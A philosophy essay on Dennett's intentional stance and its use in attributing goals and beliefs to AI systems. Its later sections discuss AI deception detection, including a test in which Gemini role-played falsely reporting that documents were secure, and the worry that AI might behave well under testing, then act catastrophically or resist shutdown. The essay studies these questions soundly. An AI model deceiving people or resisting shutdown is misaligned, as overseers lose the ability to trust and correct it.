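The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, proposed a stricter test for when describing something in terms of beliefs is justified. When a chameleon flicks out its tongue and catches a fly, we might say that it wants the fly and thinks this is the way to get it. But if one simple mechanism links the fly's position to the tongue's movement, most people would say "Oh, so that's all it was!", and Bennett thinks they would be right. A thermostat fails the test for the same reason, because its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, which covers everything we might explain by saying that it wants the room to be at 68.

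An animal may get food by running, climbing, digging, swimming or keeping still, in response to many different sights, sounds and smells. Each episode has a chemical explanation, but Bennett thinks it incredible that one mechanism covers all of them and nothing else. In every episode, the animal had evidence that some action would get it food, and it took that action. This pattern lets us predict that the animal will go after a rabbit "somehow", even if we don't know how. Bennett's "unity condition" is that we are entitled to attribute beliefs and desires only if they bring together a range of behaviour that no single mechanism explains.

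This answers part of Nozick's objection. The philosopher Donald Davidson took Bennett to mean that an animal could lose its beliefs when somebody discovered a mechanism. Bennett replied that the condition depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anyone knows about it. The engineer's knowledge therefore doesn't affect whether the thermostat has beliefs, and the Martian's doesn't affect whether we do. The condition also makes "only from that stance" a claim to check for each system. It is false of the thermostat and probably true of the broker, whose possible orders share no physical feature.

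Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, recommended the condition to Dennett as the justification his theory needed. He also advised Dennett to stop talking about "stances", because it made him sound as if he thought we could attribute beliefs to anything we liked. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, was not persuaded that the condition could separate real believers from the rest. He replied that what one theorist calls a unifying concept, another will call "inflationary shorthand for a mere disjunction of tropisms" (a list of automatic reactions).

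A Martian could write out such a list for the hungry animal. If the list has thousands of entries, describing the animal's behavior in terms of food is much shorter and also leads us to expect reactions we haven't yet observed. If the list has three entries, the advantage is slight. Bennett accepts that his condition is a matter of degree, so he and Dennett disagree less about animals than about thermostats, which Bennett wants to exclude and Dennett is willing to keep at the bottom of the scale.

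### A second pattern in the brain

Some realists would reply that none of this shows that beliefs exist. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a passage from Dennett's 1987 book describing an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, "there are no such things as beliefs". They can't see how adopting a stance could help. Either forests have the function of preventing soil erosion or they don't, and telling a story in which the Tree Fairy fights Father Erosion doesn't change that. Similarly, if there are no beliefs, interpreting people as having them won't create any.

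Dennett had given critics reason to read him this way. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published in the early 1980s), Stich quotes an earlier passage in which Dennett called beliefs "idealized fictions" that help us predict action. But the objection is weaker against the Martian argument, because Dennett agrees there that adopting a stance changes nothing.

Bennett distinguishes the question of whether statements such as "she believes that it is raining" are objectively true from the question of whether there are objects called beliefs. Someone can have a real limp without there being an extra object, the limp, in the leg. Dennett's reply to Nozick depends on there being true statements about what people believe, and the sentence that Fodor and Lepore quote may deny only that beliefs exist as objects.

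Fodor and Lepore also deny that prediction depends on assuming people to be rational. We can predict that the moon will look bigger to our friends when it is near the horizon, or that a certain chess player will fall for another knight fork, just because we know these things reliably happen. If Fodor and Lepore are right, Dennett has misdescribed how we detect the patterns. But the Martians still couldn't use these regularities, because they ignore how things look to people and what people intend.

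Dennett distinguishes two claims that he thinks people confuse. The first, which he considers "confirmed beyond skepticism", is that there is a real pattern in people's behaviour. The second, which Fodor wanted but Dennett thought unproved, is that a matching pattern in the brain produces the behaviour, with a separate inner state for each belief, built up from parts as a sentence is from words. Dennett expected some version of the second claim to prove correct, because a brain has to cope with an almost unlimited range of situations using a limited number of cells, and human language is our only model of a system that can represent so much with so little. But he describes this as the argument "what else could it be?", and adds in a note that every detailed proposal so far had itself run into an explosion of possibilities.

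Dennett returns to the dots to show how the first pattern could exist without the second. He scatters black dots so that they cluster loosely around five positions, with no edges. He then repeatedly places a small window on the picture at random and turns all the dots inside it to the majority colour. Something like bar code gradually appears, with fairly sharp edges, although the process doesn't contain the rule "ten black, ten white". Dennett suspects that putting beliefs into words sharpens them in a similar way. The dots show only that this is possible, and they aren't evidence about brains.

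Fodor and Dennett would draw different conclusions from evidence about brains. By Dennett's account, Fodor wouldn't count beliefs as real unless we could also find the pattern, more clearly, in the structures of the brain. If neuroscientists didn't find it there, Fodor would have to conclude that successful predictions had misled us. Dennett would conclude only that the brain produces the pattern in some other way. He cares about the record of predictions, and points out that people have got rich by selling astrology but never by betting on it. His view would be in trouble if neuroscience produced a description of people that was as easy to use as talk of beliefs and much more accurate. The philosopher Paul Churchland expected this to happen, and Dennett offered to discuss betting odds with anyone who agreed.

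### When two interpretations work equally well

Dennett's mild realism implies that there may be no fact about exactly what a person believes when they are deceiving themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. A stronger realist would find this hard to accept. Such people don't fit the assumption of rationality well enough for the intentional stance to show clearly what they believe. Dennett compares them to a partly melted amplifier whose wiring diagram nobody could now draw. When a person's beliefs are indeterminate in this way, he thinks the indeterminacy is itself an objective fact.

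Dennett went further in 1991 with an example in which two people, Brown and Jones, each have a detailed interpretation of a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well and attribute their mistakes to noise. They usually agree, but Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett says that even if Ella does kill herself, this needn't show that Brown's interpretation was better, because Brown has been wrong on other occasions, such as when she ordered the lobster and not the steak. If each of them is right in some of these disagreements, and neither can find a way to improve, there may be two real patterns in Ella's behaviour and no fact about which one gives her true beliefs.

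Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison makes the problem look too easy, since Brown and Jones disagree about what will happen. He admits that the choice between their patterns "would indeed be up to the observer", which concedes a small part of Nozick's point. But only some particular beliefs depend on the observer in this way, and both observers still find that Ella is a believer.

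It is also hard to say how often this happens. In 1981 Dennett called the problem "practically negligible" for human beings, and borrowed McCarthy's comparison of interpretation to code-breaking. A short coded message may have two unrelated solutions, but a long one almost never does, and a human life is like a very long message. Ella is imaginary, and Dennett gives no example of a real person with two equally good interpretations that differ over something so important.

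If Fodor were right, examining Ella's brain could settle the matter, because it would either contain an intention to kill herself or not. Dennett grants that in the last moments before she pulled the trigger, a close enough look at the details would favour Brown. He says this doesn't refute Jones, because anyone who studied those details would have given up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance, and both interpreters had agreed to treat such details as noise. His reply is easier to accept in the lobster case than in the case of Ella pulling the trigger.

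## Attributing goals and beliefs to AI systems

If Dennett is right, whether a system has goals doesn't depend on how well anyone understands its machinery. Some researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, take the Martian example to show almost the opposite, that being an agent is relative to the observer. In their view, people are agents to one another but might not be to Martians who can calculate their every move, and an AI system is an agent to anyone who predicts it best by assuming it has beliefs and goals.

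In *True Believers*, Dennett rejects the conclusion of Nozick's objection, that whether something has beliefs depends on who is observing it. The alignment reading still keeps a good deal of Dennett's view. Its defenders agree that the patterns in behaviour are objective, and add only that how well the intentional stance models a system depends on who is using it. But if being an agent also depended on the observer, a chatbot could stop being an agent once engineers worked out how it operates, even if its behaviour didn't change. There would be just as much reason to worry that it might resist being switched off.

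### New situations

Another dispute in alignment is about what successful predictions prove. Researchers fear that an AI system could behave well in every test and then do something catastrophic once people rely on it. Critics of the intentional stance object that even if we have predicted everything a system has done so far by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, this doesn't show what it will do in unfamiliar circumstances. To argue that the system is dangerous, we would need to know why the predictions succeeded, which takes evidence about its internal workings, its training or how similar systems have behaved.

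Defenders of the intentional stance reply that we can require a goal-based model to predict behaviour in new situations as well as behaviour already observed, and use evidence about the mechanism to judge whether it will. I think this rescues the stance as an account of what an agent is, but defenders still have to accept that evidence about danger must come from outside the stance.

*Discovering Agents* suggests a test that helps a little. An agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the right size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Experimenters can therefore change the effects of an AI system's actions and see whether it adapts. This exposes some accidental successes, but only under the changes they try.

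Unlike us, a Martian could calculate what the system would do in a new situation from an exact description of it, and he would be right even where the goal-based prediction failed. But as with the stockbroker's calls, calculating one case after another wouldn't show him what the cases had in common, such as the system's resistance to being switched off.

### Agents and devices

To judge how well the intentional stance predicts a system, we need to compare it with another way of predicting that system. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares it with a mechanical description. The paper describes a "device" by directly specifying its response to each input, and an "agent" by specifying a goal and assuming that the agent mostly does whatever would best achieve it.

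Newton's laws describe a falling stone more simply than a goal does, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves its curved path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room close to the set temperature". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has a part that chooses strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this part would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, so "it wants to win at Go" is a much simpler description.

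Orseau and colleagues start with even odds and update them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. If *M*ₐ is the probability that all the agent descriptions together give to the observed behaviour, and *M*_d is the same for the device descriptions, then:

P(agent | behaviour) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*_d)

They tried this on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with four coloured balloons. Described as an agent, the triangle had any one of the balloons as its goal and occasionally slipped at random. Described as a device, it chose each move based on its previous move and the contents of the cell in front of it. The method classed a triangle that followed the walls as a device and one that headed for a balloon as an agent, even if it sometimes switched to another balloon.

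Suppose the triangle takes ten steps straight towards the red balloon across empty cells, and each step is the only best move. This path has a probability of about 1/44 under the agent descriptions and 1/286 under the device descriptions, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 87 per cent. If we had allowed for a hundred possible goals, and still only one of them fitted the path, the probability under the agent descriptions would drop to 1/1,100, and the probability that the triangle is an agent would drop to 21 per cent, even though it had taken the same path.

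Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer is relative to the observer in this way, and they suggest that the starting probabilities could also depend on how much computing the observer can do. Suppose a Martian judges descriptions only by their length, not by how long they take to use. He can then redescribe any agent as a device by writing a program that contains the goal and a procedure for working out how to achieve it. The procedure adds a fixed length to the description, however much behaviour he has to explain, so he never has a strong reason to stop using the word "device". But his program still contains the goal, so he has found the same pattern and given it a different name.

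To prevent this, Orseau and colleagues consider a rule that also penalises slow calculations. That penalty is reasonable for us but would matter little to one of Dennett's Martians.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, raise a more general difficulty. They prove that for any system whose past fully determines its next output, there is some goal and some environment for which its behaviour is the single best policy. An observer who is free to invent goals can therefore describe any such system as perfectly rational, much as Dennett did with the lectern. McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone can distinguish agents from other systems by behaviour alone. At the least, the observer needs a reason to prefer some goals to others, such as having chosen them before seeing what the system does.

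### A mouse that usually finds the cheese

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare goal-based prediction with chance. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

MEG_U(π) = max over π\* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π\*(*D* | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(*D*)|) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual behaviour, and *U* is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how well it satisfies the proposed goal. *D* is a decision, Pa_D is the information the decision can depend on, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of available actions. π\* is a model of how something pursuing the goal would behave. Each level of success has one such model, which is the most random behaviour that achieves that level, so it adds no assumptions beyond the goal and how good the system is at reaching it. The formula calculates how much better the best of these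 models predicts the system's behaviour than random guessing would.

Suppose a mouse has cheese to its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model predicts that it will go towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Using natural logarithms, this model's average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, while guessing at random scores log(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

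A mouse that always avoided the cheese would get the same high score for goal-directedness as one that always sought it, because the goal of reaching the cheese, when reversed, predicts the avoiding mouse's behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this result can give the avoiding mouse a negative score.

Dennett's lectern scores zero, whatever desire we make up for it. It has only one available action, so a random guess predicts its behavior with probability 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Like the compression test, this measure excludes the lectern regardless of what any particular observer already knew.

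The score also doesn't depend on how well other methods predict the system's behaviour. A Martian who followed every particle in the mouse would predict all its turns correctly, including the 20 per cent that take it away from the cheese, but the mouse would still score 0.19. Similarly, a thermostat's score is the same whether or not an engineer understands how it works. If the thermostat always chooses correctly between heating and not heating, it scores 0.69 per decision, as much as the perfect mouse. Dennett could accept this result, because the maximum score rises with the number of decisions and available actions, so people and complicated AI systems can score far higher.

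### Whether the score is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness scores show only how well a formal model fits a system, and don't objectively measure anything in the system itself. They ask us to imagine that both of a mouse's paths lead into the same black hole. Random and optimal behaviour would then look identical, and they think whether the mouse has the goal of reaching the black hole depends on how we set up the model. Even with ordinary cheese instead of a black hole, the mouse may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

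The lectern is a better example for them than the black hole. If somebody models the lectern as choosing between staying, going left and going right, and says that it wants to stay, it scores log 3, or about 1.10, because it always stays. That is higher than the perfect mouse's score. The formula doesn't account for the fact that two of the three actions were never available.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a bad model can produce a silly score, but whether a lectern can move doesn't depend on who is modelling it. Two people who agree on the available actions and the proposed goal will get the same score. The score is therefore relative to those choices, but it isn't a matter of opinion, and Dennett's reply to Nozick needs only this much objectivity. Exactly what the mouse wants is a harder question, and sometimes its behaviour may not settle it, as mild realism would lead us to expect.

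Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that we can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting many numbers), each on one of two sorting tasks, then used another program to predict from a network's numbers which task it had learned. The predictions were no better than chance. They conclude that a network doesn't encode its goal directly, since many different sets of numbers can serve the same goal. A Martian could still identify the task by running each network on examples from both tasks and seeing which examples it sorted correctly.

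### Reading every weight

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its output depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that its developers set by training it on a vast amount of text. The developers can read every weight and record every step of the calculation, so they know far more about the model's machinery than neuroscientists know about a brain. But they usually have to run the model to find out what it will write. They are in much the same position as the scientists in Dennett's fable of the two black boxes, who could trace every step and still not know what the lights meant.

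List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that looking only at a system's low-level algorithms would fail to capture what it can do as an agent. He gives the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. His intention explains the movement better than the exact state of his brain does, because the intention is the cause that makes a difference. He would still have raised his arm if a few neurons had been in a different state, but not if he had intended to vote "no". An AI system's action may depend on one of its goals in the same way. A Martian couldn't discover this by tracing a single calculation. He would have to vary the numbers, see which changes altered the action, and notice that those were the ones that altered the goal.

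Unlike Dennett, List treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that something is an agent, not as what makes it one. He compares it to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive. But he also says we shouldn't credit a chess computer with making choices, because we can explain it perfectly well without them. He would credit a more complex AI system with making choices if other explanations were "practically infeasible".

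Every explanation is feasible for a Martian, so this comes close to Nozick's assumption that a thing is not a believer for observers who can predict it without attributing beliefs to it. List can reply that the Martian merely lacks one piece of evidence, just as someone who loses her licence loses evidence that she can drive but not the ability. But then our ability to explain the chess computer in other ways is only weak evidence that it makes no choices.

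### Models that play parts

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) addresses a practical problem in detecting when an AI system is strategically deceiving people, which means trying to give them a false belief in order to achieve something. To test a detector, researchers need examples of such deception, and to identify those they have to know what the system believes and wants. We can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and then infer its beliefs from what it does, but we often don't know a language model's goals or its beliefs.

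In one test, the model is told that it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. The President asks whether there has been a breach and whether the documents are still secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, which contradicted the information it had been given. But it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues told it to stop role-playing in tests of this kind, it nearly always went back to calling itself Gemini. It was probably writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone.

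In another experiment, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. This time they found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the idea, which they took as a sign that the instruction had changed its belief about itself. Asking Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

As Dennett recommends, the researchers attributed different beliefs and aims to the model and checked which of them predicted what it did next. Their results also show why this method is harder to use on a language model than on a person. A single sentence may change what the model believes, or only the role it is playing, and the method is less useful if we have to work out the model's beliefs again in every conversation. Smith and colleagues add that if a model only talks, we have no actions to compare with its words.

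Complete access to the weights wouldn't solve this problem by itself, because researchers need known examples of deception to learn which internal activity goes with it. There may also be no single activity to find. Smith and colleagues mention a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent could learn to expect these attacks even if nothing inside the program represents a discovered attack and it finds each one through a separate search. They don't think language models are likely to work exactly this way, but if one did, a Martian who looked only for a deception mechanism might find none, even though the model regularly deceived people.

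### What access to the internals can settle

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein take this and similar findings as strong evidence that language models represent the world.

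Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, are more cautious about such findings. They point out that researchers got very different results from Othello models when they classified the game in terms of "my turn" and "your turn" instead of black and white. The researchers had access to all the model's numbers either way, but they couldn't tell from the numbers which classification to try.

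Friedman and Duede also argue that probes can't yet distinguish believing something from merely accepting it for some purpose. A defence lawyer, for example, may act throughout a trial on the assumption that her client is innocent without believing it. To find out whether she believes it, we would have to see what she says and does elsewhere, when less depends on it. They recommend studying language models in the same way, by varying the conversation, the stakes and the tools available. They think that even perfect access to a model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient for telling whether it has desires, just as, in a comparison they borrow from neuroscience, nobody would discover flight by examining an ostrich feather.

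This is a good reason not to rely on probes alone, but it doesn't show that a Martian would lack information. The weights determine how likely the model is to give any particular reply in any conversation, and he could calculate all of these probabilities. He would still have to compare them across many conversations to tell belief from acceptance, and he would then be studying the model's behaviour, even if he never ran it.

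Goldstein and Levinstein reach no firm conclusion about whether language models have beliefs and desires. They find the best evidence for them in coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. A coding agent may break a large task into parts, write the code, test it and try something else when the plan fails. It is natural to say that the agent believes certain things about the code and wants to do what the user asked. But its goals come from the user's instructions, it typically starts each session with no memory of the last, and a small change in wording can greatly change what it does.

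They consider this instability the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two possible answers. Perhaps each session produces a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and doesn't care about the poem another wrote yesterday. Or perhaps one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, and the model doesn't always say what it believes.

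Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for philosophers who think beliefs are inner representations, because researchers can examine everything inside a language model. For Dennett, examining the internals would help only indirectly. A Martian could use them to calculate what the model would do in every possible session, but would then have to check whether one goal, such as pleasing the user, predicted the results better than a separate goal for each session.
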